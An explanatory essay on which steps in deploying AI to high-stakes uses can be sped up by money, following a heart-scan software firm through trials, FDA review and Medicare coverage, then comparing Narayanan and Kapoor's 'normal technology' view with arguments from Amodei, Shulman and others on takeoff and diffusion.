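# Which steps in AI deployment resist acceleration by spending and investment

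## The path from a working AI system to high-stakes use, and what money can shorten

Deployment is the stage between building an AI system and relying on it. A system may do a task well in a laboratory for years before anyone uses it, because its makers still have to test it on real cases, get permission to sell it, find someone to pay for it and persuade organisations to change how they work. Deployment lag is the time between a system becoming technically able to do a task and being routinely used for it. The lag matters most in high-stakes uses, such as diagnosis, driving and flight, which are those where an error can cause death, serious injury or a large irreversible loss.

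Investors have put enormous sums into AI, which speeds up some of the work by paying for chips, engineers and data. It is much less clear that money can speed up a clinical trial or a regulator's decision. This is partly why some people expect AI to transform the economy within a few years and others expect it to take decades. The effect of money differs from one step to the next, so it is useful to follow a single product through all of them.

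### One product, from the laboratory to the ward

Suppose a company has written a working program that reads CT scans of the heart (three-dimensional X-ray images) and reports which narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow. Heartflow, a real Californian firm, sells similar software. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual report to US investors, gives an unusually full record of the path from a working program to medical use, though a company writing for its shareholders has a strong incentive to present its evidence favorably.

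The company must first gather evidence that the program is right about patients whose data were not used to build it. The company designs its study to meet the expectations of the regulator, which will judge the result. Hospitals have to agree to take part, patients have to consent, and the company has to wait until enough suitable patients turn up. NXT, the trial behind Heartflow's first product, studied 254 patients at ten centres who were already due for an invasive examination of their arteries. Judged against a pressure measurement taken inside the artery, the software was right for 86 per cent of vessels, compared with 65 per cent for the scan alone. Evidence time is the time needed to gather the data that an application must contain.

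The application then goes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States. Its staff read the file, send questions and wait for the answers. Review time is the time an authority takes to decide on a complete application. According to RegDataLab's database entry *510(k) DEN130045*, the FDA received Heartflow's first request on 4 November 2013 and granted it on 26 November 2014, 387 days later.

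Permission to sell a product does not oblige anyone to pay for it. In the United States, the payer to persuade is usually Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, because private insurers often decide after it does. *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration to Medicare* (Sexton, Perl and colleagues, 2023) separates the payment step into coverage, coding and payment. Coverage is the decision that Medicare will pay for a type of service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, can make that decision for the whole country, or the regional contractors that handle Medicare's claims can make it for their own areas. Coding gives the service a number that a hospital can put on a bill, and the American Medical Association, a doctors' body, writes the codes for procedures. Payment sets how much Medicare will pay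 for the service.

At the coding step, the association grants a permanent code only to a service that many doctors across the country already perform and that the medical literature supports. A product must therefore already be widely used to get the code that makes wide use easy, and temporary codes only partly solve this problem. Three medical societies petitioned on Heartflow's behalf, citing growing use, clinical evidence and new practice guidelines. Its permanent code took effect in January 2024, nine years after the FDA's decision.

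Each hospital then decides whether to buy. In the imaginary case, the head of radiology likes the program, the finance office wants to know what insurers will pay, and the computing department has to check that scans can safely leave the building. None of these people answers to the company or the FDA. Heartflow employs one group of salespeople to open new accounts and another to increase use at existing ones, even though its software needs no new equipment and is priced per analysis, which ought to remove the usual fight over capital budgets.

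That second group exists because buying is not using. One doctor has to order the right scan, and the doctor who reads it has to choose to run the analysis. Heartflow estimates that its platform handled about 19 per cent of coronary CT scans in the United States in 2025, eleven years after the FDA first let it sell. (The ceiling is well below 100 per cent. The flow analysis is meant only for patients with an artery narrowed by 40 to 90 per cent.)

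### Serial steps and the critical path

Most of these steps are serial, meaning that one cannot begin until another has ended, so their durations add up. Suppose the imaginary company needs 6 months to finish its software, 12 to run its trial and 24 to get through review and payment, for a total of 42 months. If better tools let its programmers finish in half the time, the company would save 3 months, or 7 per cent of the total. Even if the software took no time at all, the total would still be 36 months. Halving the 24-month step would save a whole year.

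The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, and it sets the shortest possible total time. Speeding up work outside that chain does not shorten the total. For example, if the company can spend 9 months negotiating with hospitals while it waits for review and payment, finishing those talks in 3 months would not shorten the total, because the wait still takes 24 months. Likewise, faster AI research can shorten the total by no more than the time research takes on the critical path.

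It also suggests a way to save time without anyone working faster. If the 24 months were split into 12 for the regulator and 12 for the payer, and the two ran side by side, the total would drop from 42 months to 30. American agencies are trying roughly this. McDermott+'s *RAPID pathway speeds coverage but raises evidentiary stakes*, a consultancy's briefing, explains that CMS normally requires FDA authorisation before it starts a national coverage decision, which then typically takes nine to 12 months. In April CMS (2026) announced a pathway called RAPID, under which it would publish its proposed coverage decision on the day the FDA authorises a device. Coverage could then begin about two months later, instead of the usual year or more.

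An earlier programme that let the FDA and CMS review the same trial data at the same time gives reason for caution. RAPS's *FDA, CMS propose new parallel review pathway for breakthrough devices* reports that the programme had drawn 97 requests by December 2024, and that two devices had completed it. RAPID is also narrow. CMS's *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway* (2026) limits it to devices that the FDA has designated as breakthroughs and whose makers have not yet begun the main trial.

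### Throughput and latency

People who propose to fix a slow agency by hiring often confuse throughput, the number of products that get through a step in a year, with latency, the time each product takes to get through it.

Imagine an agency with ten reviewers, where each file occupies one reviewer for a year. It decides ten files a year. Hire ten more reviewers and it decides twenty, so throughput has doubled, but a company that applies tomorrow still waits a year. Latency has not moved. Things are different if files have been piling up. Suppose twenty arrive each year at the agency that can handle ten. After three years about thirty are waiting, and the next applicant faces three years before anyone opens its file. Here new reviewers help a great deal, right up to the point where the pile is gone. After that they add capacity and leave the year of reading as it was. (How much bigger budgets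 have really sped up regulators is a matter for measurement, and the toy agency cannot settle it.)

Medicare's national coverage decisions have both a latency problem and a throughput problem. Each decision takes nine to 12 months, and Sexton and colleagues report that CMS began only three or four a year from 2018 to 2021. Their sample, drawn from four years of FDA authorisations, contained 64 novel products that needed new coverage of some kind, or about 16 a year. The national route could not have handled that many, so most had to look to regional contractors or new billing codes. RAPID, as proposed, would mainly reduce latency. Whether CMS will also have the staff to take on more devices is a separate question.

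### Five kinds of wait

When a product is delayed, the cause may be a queue, a fixed legal period, evidence that builds up only with time, a rule that nobody has written yet, or an organisation that has not adapted. Extra money has a different effect in each case.

A queue is a wait caused by too few reviewers or too little capacity. The file is complete and the law allows a decision, but nobody has got to it. This is the easiest kind of wait to shorten with money, because the agency can hire more staff, though they take time to train. The money has to come from the agency's budget, however, and even a rich applicant can add to that budget only where the law provides for fees.

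A fixed legal period lasts just as long however much a company spends. When CMS proposes a national coverage decision, for example, a statute gives the public 30 days to comment. A company could pay for lobbying to change the statute, but otherwise the only way to save time is to start the comment period sooner. RAPID saves months this way while keeping the full 30 days.

Money can shorten only part of the wait for trial evidence. Paying for more hospitals speeds up enrolment, but the trial must then follow its patients. Heartflow's DECIDE study, which began in March 2024, enrolled about 22,000 patients at 30 sites in roughly two years. But one of its aims is to see how patients fare a year after their scans, and spending more can't shorten that year. PRECISE, the firm's large randomised trial, followed 2,103 people for a median of 11.8 months. SCOT-HEART, a Scottish trial of the CT scan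 itself, reported 41 per cent fewer deaths and non-fatal heart attacks after five years of follow-up.

A company can shorten the follow-up by studying a different question. In a study called DECODE, Heartflow showed three cardiologists the scans of 100 patients, asked for a treatment plan, then added the software's analysis of the fatty deposits in the arteries and asked again. The plan changed for 66 per cent of the patients. Heartflow did not have to wait to see who had a heart attack, and it says the study supported Medicare's decision to cover the product. This evidence is weaker, since a changed plan need not be a better one. The regulator and the payer decide whether it is strong enough, and the company cannot buy that decision.

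Approval can take longer when no rule exists for a product's type. Heartflow's first product had no close predecessor on the market, so it went through the FDA's De Novo route for novel devices. The process took 387 days and created a new category, "coronary vascular physiologic simulation software". A later version could use the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record for that version runs from 30 July to 6 December 2018, or 129 days, a third as long. Some of the time saved must have come from reviewers already knowing the product, but having an existing category surely helped.

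Heartflow's second product, which analyzes fatty deposits, got a permanent billing code a little over three years after FDA clearance, compared with nine years for its first. It already had a temporary code in 2021, and four of Medicare's seven regional contractors agreed to cover it from November 2024, according to Heartflow.

Money can pay for lawyers, draft standards and the studies that a rule-writer would want to see. It cannot make an authority take up the subject, and writing the rule involves further waits. For example, CMS announced the RAPID pathway in April 2026, issued the formal proposal in August and took comments until 13 October, as King & Spalding's *A Breakthrough for Breakthrough Device Coverage* notes. The pathway takes effect only when the agency publishes a final notice.

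The last kind of wait is for organisations to adapt. Hospitals have to change which test they order first, who reads the result and what happens next. Heartflow's flow analysis has a permanent code and coverage policies that reach about 99 per cent of insured Americans, so by 2025 regulation and insurance coverage can explain little of why its share of scans is modest. Spending on trainers, salespeople and software that fits into existing systems helps, but adaptation is still slow because staff learn the new routine by working in it.

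Measured delays usually combine several of these. By the end of 2022, only 28 of the 64 products that Sexton and colleagues followed had reached at least nominal Medicare coverage, and they estimate the median wait at 5.7 years from FDA authorisation. The difference in waiting time between products with the strongest trials and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that missing evidence was not the main cause of delay, although a sample of 64 could miss a real difference. The size of the manufacturer mattered much more. Five years after authorisation, the estimated chance of coverage was 68 per cent for firms with at least 200 employees and 19 per cent for smaller ones.

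That gap is the best sign in these data that resources shorten the payment step. Sexton and colleagues suggest that large firms can hire people who know the process or pay for extra analyses. Large firms may also choose products that are easier to get covered, and the study cannot separate these explanations. The study also leaves out software that falls outside the benefit categories, which are the law's list of what Medicare may pay for. The 5.7-year figure therefore does not describe the AI products with the worst payment problem.

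### What hurrying costs

The discussion so far has covered only whether money can shorten a step. Management researchers have argued for decades about how much it costs to do so when it can.

The classic statement is by Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*. They argue that a rich competitor cannot simply copy a successful firm because many valuable things are stocks, which build up over time like water in a bathtub. You can open the tap as far as you like, but the level still takes time to rise. They also argue that hurrying is wasteful, an effect they call time compression diseconomies. Students who cram a two-year business degree into one year may learn less, even with twice as much of everything except time. In research, steady spending over a given period adds more know-how than spending the same total at double the rate in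 half the time. This happens because of diminishing returns, since adding more of the other inputs yields less and less when time is fixed.

Much of what the imaginary company needs looks like this. Dierickx and Cool say a firm cannot buy customers' trust or the skills employees learn on the job ready-made, and the same is surely true of cardiologists' confidence in a program. But their evidence is mostly examples and some older research on R&D, and they say that many processes do not behave this way.

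In *Time Compression (Dis)economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) estimated the time-cost elasticity of each of 459 oil and gas investment projects from around the world, dating from 1997 to 2010. This elasticity is the percentage increase in a project's cost associated with a one per cent reduction in its duration. If a $100 million project would cost $100.4 million when finished one per cent sooner, its elasticity is 0.4. A negative elasticity means that finishing sooner saves money.

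On average, a firm could have cut $6.3 million from the cost of a project by finishing it one month sooner. Only 12 per cent of the projects showed time compression diseconomies, where finishing sooner raises the cost, although the 1989 theory predicts them for most projects.

The two results can both be right. A slow project means paying for crews, hired machinery and interest for longer, while a rushed one means paying for overtime and mistakes, so cost probably falls and then rises as the pace increases. Dierickx and Cool describe rushed projects, where going faster raises the cost. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that most real projects were slow enough to speed up before reaching that point, and they conclude that the penalty exists but is rarer than the literature had assumed. However, their $6.3 million figure should not be assumed to apply to every firm. The firms that compressed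 time more efficiently tended to be larger and have experienced management, and a well-run company may finish both early and cheaply without either causing the other.

The finding is encouraging for the steps in AI deployment that a developer runs itself. For the imaginary company, recruiting patients at thirty hospitals may well be cheaper as well as quicker than recruiting at ten, since it would pay its trial staff for fewer months. But the finding comes from oil companies, which largely set their own schedules. They can add a crew, order the pipes early or start the second phase before the first is complete. Even in that industry, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that greater efficiency was associated with political stability and economic development, which a firm cannot buy.

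An elasticity estimated on oil projects is of little use where an outside authority sets the timeline, because the applicant's spending does not change the duration at all. Delay still costs the company money, since it keeps paying its engineers while the FDA reviews its application. It would gladly give up much of that money for an earlier decision, but in most cases nobody can lawfully sell it one.

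## The view that institutions set the pace

Heartflow took eleven years to go from FDA permission to use on about a fifth of US coronary CT scans. Some researchers expect AI to spread about as slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, however good the models become. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

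Narayanan and Kapoor count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they put AI in the same class. Narayanan compared AI to the industrial revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers. They do not think AI is about to stop improving, and their forecast of slow effects is meant to hold even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many people in 2025, some of them took a new interest in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that these readers had misunderstood it.

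### The argument, stage by stage

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through an economy, which may require firms, laws and social norms to change. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and AI does good or harm mostly when people deploy it.

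The stages also need different measurements. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, pairs methods with benchmarks, products with studies of how much they help professionals, early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic statistics. A record benchmark score therefore shows progress in methods but little about the other three stages.

Product development is slow in high-stakes fields because developers have to establish reliability in the real world. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, and the driving produced better data for improving the software. But this took more than two decades,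 because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. A company with more money can buy more cars, but it can't responsibly deploy them all until the previous round has shown that they are ready.

A high average score can also hide the failures that matter most. In his keynote, Narayanan gave the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) with 70 per cent accuracy. It might succeed every time on 70 per cent of tasks, and a firm could safely give it those. Or it might have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, which would make it nearly useless for unattended work. His team measured this consistency, as well as how agents handle small changes in their surroundings, whether they can tell when they have failed, and whether their failures can be undone. Over about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply,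 but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision and handling high-stakes tasks. He hopes reliability will keep improving.

Adoption takes time because people have to learn what a product is good for and where it fails. A company can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of users in a day, but far fewer will change how they work, and surveys that count anyone who has tried AI don't distinguish between the two groups. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI developers may have to learn it sector by sector, or even firm by firm, and privacy rules limit how much of it they can pool.

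According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, individual habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while wider institutional reforms that need many parties to act together are harder to predict and may not happen at all. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

The final premise is that better models do not remove these limits, because the limits lie outside the models. A drug proposed by AI would still need clinical trials, which Narayanan says often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks that software can speed up, so the tasks that are still slow tend to be slow for other reasons. Even in software engineering, where AI has advanced very quickly, Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make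 up perhaps a third of the work. The rest includes working out what customers need, testing the result and taking responsibility for it.

Money can still help. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan urges governments to invest in things that become more valuable as automation increases, including worker training, open data and energy infrastructure. AI companies have also begun to spend on the later stages. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models. If the argument is right, an extra dollar should do more there than in building a better model, although neither Narayanan nor Kapoor has estimated how much time it would save.

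### The historical and medical cases

In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a child will be mistreated. Most of these systems relied on decades-old statistics, usually simple regression on a few hand-picked inputs. None used transformers, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. They say safety is a major reason, since a complex model is harder to test for every situation that might arise.

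Safety may not explain all of the lag. If a complex model predicts someone's future only slightly better than a simple one, an agency loses little by keeping the simple one. The list would then be weak evidence of how the same agency would treat a product far better than the one it had.

The main medical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is a tool from Epic, which sells records software to hospitals. The tool was meant to warn doctors that a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal testing, but in hospitals, according to the essay, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its training inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the model had learned partly from diagnoses that doctors had already made, which could not help it warn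 them earlier.

The case is good evidence that a test can badly overstate how well a product will work, but much weaker evidence that high-stakes AI spreads slowly, because hospitals were already using the tool when it failed. Automated share trading followed a similar course. It is thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, and new curbs on trading came only afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation often enforces the safety limits they describe. Those limits may be much looser where no regulator has to approve a product first.

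The sepsis tool also isn't evidence that the problem would persist with better technology. Someone checking the inputs carefully could have found the error before any hospital used the tool, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods for catching such errors to improve a great deal.

Factory electrification is a better example of a delay that good technology could not remove. Narayanan and Kapoor take it from the economist Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, yet electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Switching to it did not make factories much more efficient. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which required new buildings, new ways of controlling the work, more autonomy for workers, and different hiring and training. Nobody knew in advance how to do this,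 and firms across many industries worked it out by experimenting.

A better dynamo would not have helped much, because owners did not know how to organise an electric factory. But for most of those 40 years, an owner who looked at the results of switching would have seen little reason to hurry, so the example doesn't show how quickly owners would have moved if the gains had been large and obvious from the start.

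The economist Batabyal (2026), writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the case for treating AI as a powerful but ordinary technology compelling. However, he provides no new measurement of how long institutions take to adapt.

### Delays today and delays later

People often conflate two claims about these delays: that AI takes years to reach high-stakes use today, and that it will still take years when AI is far more capable and each year of waiting means giving up far more. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

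To support the claim about today, researchers need to find out, for many fields, when a system could first do a task, when people began to use it routinely, and what caused the gap. The median wait of 5.7 years between FDA authorisation and Medicare coverage is evidence of this kind, though it covers only part of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say more empirical work on these lags would be useful.

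The claim about the future needs evidence from cases where a technology became much better, or the losses from waiting grew much larger, but the delay stayed about the same. Electrification does not quite fit, for the reason just given, and neither does the sepsis tool. Computers and the internet also took decades to spread, but they could do little of the work of adapting organisations to use them. Critics of the normal-technology view think advanced AI could do much of that work.

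The Knight First Amendment Institute essay comes closest to direct evidence when it compares driverless-car companies, which had a lot to gain from moving fast. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause commercial success here. If so, competition can reinforce caution by giving even a company in a hurry good reason not to skip steps.

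I would not generalize very far from four companies, though, and the fourth, Tesla, had also been aggressive and had not clearly suffered for it when the paper was written.

Also, that race was for a taxi business, and companies and governments may behave differently if they believe a few months' lead in AI will decide who dominates an industry or wins a war.

The forecast also depends partly on what people choose. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power are, "and should be", external to AI systems, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. A government that wanted faster deployment could relax some of those limits. We can't infer from how long past societies took to adapt that future ones will tolerate the same delay when they have more to gain from ending it.

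### What changed in 2026

The biggest qualification concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI by automating AI research. The 2025 essay said the argument for slow effects applied even if progress in methods could be sped up without limit. But five months later, a footnote in the guide said the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement were achieved. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan included a similar condition in the main argument, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity of this kind.

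He did not shorten his forecast. In the same talk he argued that self-improving AI would make its quickest gains where a computer can check the results, such as in speed and efficiency, but would still have to wait for clinical trials. He also expects AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades even if models stop improving, because people will gradually remove the barriers to using the models they already have.

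In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the diffusion argument applies only to effects on jobs and the economy. Slow adoption by organisations offers little protection against misuse, because a criminal who wants to use AI for a cyberattack does not have to wait for a hospital board or a regulator. For that risk, they rely on a separate argument about whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

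Their latest statement puts more weight on shortening the delays. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation to study what holds AI back and how institutions should adapt. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI capabilities do. But they call identifying a bottleneck only the "starting point", and ask whether drug testing could be sped up, for example by replacing some experiments with computer simulations or redesigning the agencies that regulate drugs.

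They also criticise resistance to driverless cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. In the 2025 essay, driverless cars mainly illustrated why caution takes time. The newer criticism implies that some delays continue after the safety reasons for them have weakened. Reform could remove such delays without speeding up trials, and a forecast of decades becomes less secure the more common these delays are.

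## The views that the waits will give way, or will not slow AI itself

People who expect AI to change the world much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor predict tend to give one of two reasons. Some think that societies choose most of these waits and will shorten them once AI offers enough in return. Others think the waits may well last but will hardly slow AI research, because companies need no licence to do it. If the waits shorten, AI should spread quickly through medicine and industry. If they last without slowing AI research, AI could become extremely capable while hospitals still look much as they do now.

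### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made the most detailed case that the waits will shorten. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asked what would happen in the five to ten years after someone builds "powerful AI". He defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it implausible that such a system would transform the world in days, because experiments and hardware take time, but just as implausible that it would add very little.

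To work out what lies between, he borrowed economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Marginal returns to intelligence are the extra progress on a task from applying more or better thinking to it. They may be high for designing a drug and close to zero for finding out whether patients are still alive five years later.

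Amodei lists five factors that hold these returns down:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can today.
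- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, which he blames for holding back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He thinks only the last of these is absolute, and that the others limit progress heavily at first and then less as AI finds ways around them. An AI can't make a mouse age faster, but it might work out how to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. It can't cancel a legal requirement for clinical trials, but it might help improve the trial system, make trials cheaper or less necessary, or help create jurisdictions where they involve less bureaucracy.

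He predicts that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He argues that a few discoveries drive much of that progress and that the same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that talent is scarce. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others however clever the experimenter is.

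Amodei argues that clinical trials, which look like an obvious obstacle, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to tell a small benefit from chance. He is right about study size, since doubling the size of the effect in a simple trial cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. Regulators authorised the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. Even a year per drug would fit his forecast if many drugs went through at once.

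The vaccines do show that the system can move quickly when a product works very well and everyone can see the harm in waiting. But the trials also produced results quickly because the virus was spreading so widely that volunteers soon caught it. Most drugs lack that advantage. A drug against ageing would lack it too, and Amodei accepts that researchers would need some quicker measure than waiting for people to grow old.

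He also says that medicine is unusually good at putting its inventions to use. That may be true of drugs, but Heartflow's software spread slowly even after approval.

Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on an economics blog, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress because human imperfections and legal constraints are more limiting than Amodei thinks. Amodei's framework can't settle that disagreement because it identifies what limits the returns to intelligence but doesn't measure how fast any human constraint has loosened in the past.

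### Where Amodei's position moved in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei accepts that adoption will take years in some places. He therefore gives a range of one to five years for AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs, although he suspects that AI able to do most jobs will exist in much less than five years. But he thinks slow diffusion will "merely buy us time", because if established firms hesitate, startups will either help them adopt AI or take their customers.

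A month later he described two fast exponential curves to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, one for what models can do and another, slightly behind it, for their spread through the economy. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer can start using it at once, but a large company has to put it through legal and security checks, justify the cost and then roll it out to perhaps 3,000 developers. He described the result as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

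Patel suspected that people blame slow diffusion for what is really AI's lack of ability. An AI can read all of a company's documents in minutes, and a firm can copy one it has already vetted. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet firms do it constantly. So if they aren't handing whole jobs to AI, perhaps AI can't yet do those jobs. Amodei answered that the delay is real even for tools that plainly work. Patel's objection still matters for measuring deployment lag, which should be counted only from when a system can do the whole task, including the parts that no benchmark covers.

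Amodei also told Patel that regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and makes a lot of money. He cited sales of AI chips to China, which continue even though, by his account, almost everyone in Congress has reason to oppose them. The example may not apply to medicine, because chip sellers only had to prevent a new restriction, while existing law already forbids selling a new medical device without permission. If regulators do nothing, the device stays off the market.

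He is less relaxed about drugs. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) says that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and that without reform AI will "jam or overload" it. In 2024 he had stressed that drugs with large effects get through quickly. Both could happen, since a more effective drug needs a smaller trial, but many such drugs arriving at once would create a queue. He therefore wants agencies to decide now what it would take for them to accept, for example, AI predictions of toxicity or comparison groups that need fewer new volunteers. In this account, the constraint loosens through reform, which has to happen before the number of new drugs surges.

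The larger change is that Amodei now wants new waits in AI development itself, even as he wants shorter ones for the things AI invents. The same essay calls for outside testing of frontier models, similar to aircraft certification, with a government power to block their release. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

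### The argument from rivalry between states

Amodei observes that individuals usually adopt useful technologies eventually, and that the technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to be ones that societies decide on collectively. The independent researcher Carl Shulman thinks that competition between countries will overcome collective resistance too.

Shulman set out the argument in a June 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. It assumes AI and robots that can do nearly all the work people do. A country's output would then depend mainly on how fast it could build more machines, and strict rules on construction would cost it enormous amounts of income. Suppose the United States kept such rules. Shulman expects that the United Arab Emirates would allow the building if this could raise its income a hundredfold. Other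 governments would see a rival growing richer and perhaps militarily dominant, and would come under great pressure to relax their own rules.

The usual counterexample is nuclear power. Heavy regulation has made it uncompetitive in most places, even though it is much safer than fossil fuels. Shulman gives two reasons why it is a poor guide to AI. First, cheap nuclear electricity helped France, but France could not supply the whole world with it, so a few permissive countries could not capture most of the benefit. An automated economy, by contrast, could start in one place and expand through trade. Second, no country lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian reactors. Nuclear weapons did affect a country's survival, and every major power either built them or allied itself with a country that had them. He thinks advanced AI would create some of the same military pressure, along with far larger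 economic gains.

Shulman thinks the waits could last if the great powers agreed to limit the military advantage any of them could gain. Such an agreement might slow the whole process significantly, and he has reasonable hope that the powers would avoid going at full speed. But holding back AI would require all the great powers to agree, whereas a single country can restrict nuclear power on its own. He also expects voters to resist delay if they know that faster progress would soon cure diseases that are killing people.

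AI could also help governments find the waste in their own procedures. In the second part of the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman imagines that during a pandemic, AI advisers could identify which rule or official is holding up a vaccine and estimate how much sooner it would arrive if that changed. Politicians would still have to act on the advice.

The argument from rivalry is strongest for factories, power stations and weapons, which a government can permit on its own territory and which give it power over others. It is much weaker for medical AI. If a clinic in Dubai uses AI to read heart scans without a doctor, the United States loses no military advantage, and Medicare has no new reason to pay for the software. Rivalry also creates pressure only when the gains are large enough for rivals to notice. Until then, governments have little reason to hurry, so Shulman's argument is no reason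 to expect quick approvals in the years before AI can do most work.

### Critics who accept slow diffusion

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts much of their argument about institutions. It concedes that they are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but denies that this makes AI normal. Hospitals' slowness to adopt AI is evidence about hospitals and can't show how powerful the technology will be once they have adopted it. Electricity gave people better tools for carrying out their own ideas, while AI does some of the thinking, so the forty-year wait in factories may be a poor guide to AI.

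The reply also disputes some of the evidence for slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that generative AI might be spreading more slowly than personal computers did, given how little most people used it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares it instead with smartphones, search engines and social media, which became widespread within years, and objects that a survey of adults leaves out companies that build AI into their own systems. These are fair objections to how ordinary use is measured, but they don't show that approval in high-stakes fields is any faster, because none of those products had to pass a clinical trial.

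### Capability that outruns deployment

The second main reply is that the waits can remain without slowing AI development itself. A medical AI needs trials and a regulator's permission before it can treat patients, but a company can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends. If each model helps to build a better one, capability can rise a long way while the approved products stay the same.

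Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, defended a version of this view in a 2021 written debate, *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or how fast its economic effects follow. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that slightly weaker systems would come first and that people would make a great deal of money from them. Yudkowsky doubted that there would be so much economic warning. He argued that regulation could keep the earlier systems out of large sectors such as housing and health care, and that a much more dangerous system could then emerge from a laboratory before the earlier ones had changed much.

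*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes how this might happen month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses its best models to speed up its own research before releasing weaker versions to the public. Superintelligent AI arrives by the end of 2027. Governments then set up special economic zones where robots can build factories without the usual red tape. The scenario combines both replies, since the waits fail to slow research and rivalry between the United States and China later removes many of them.

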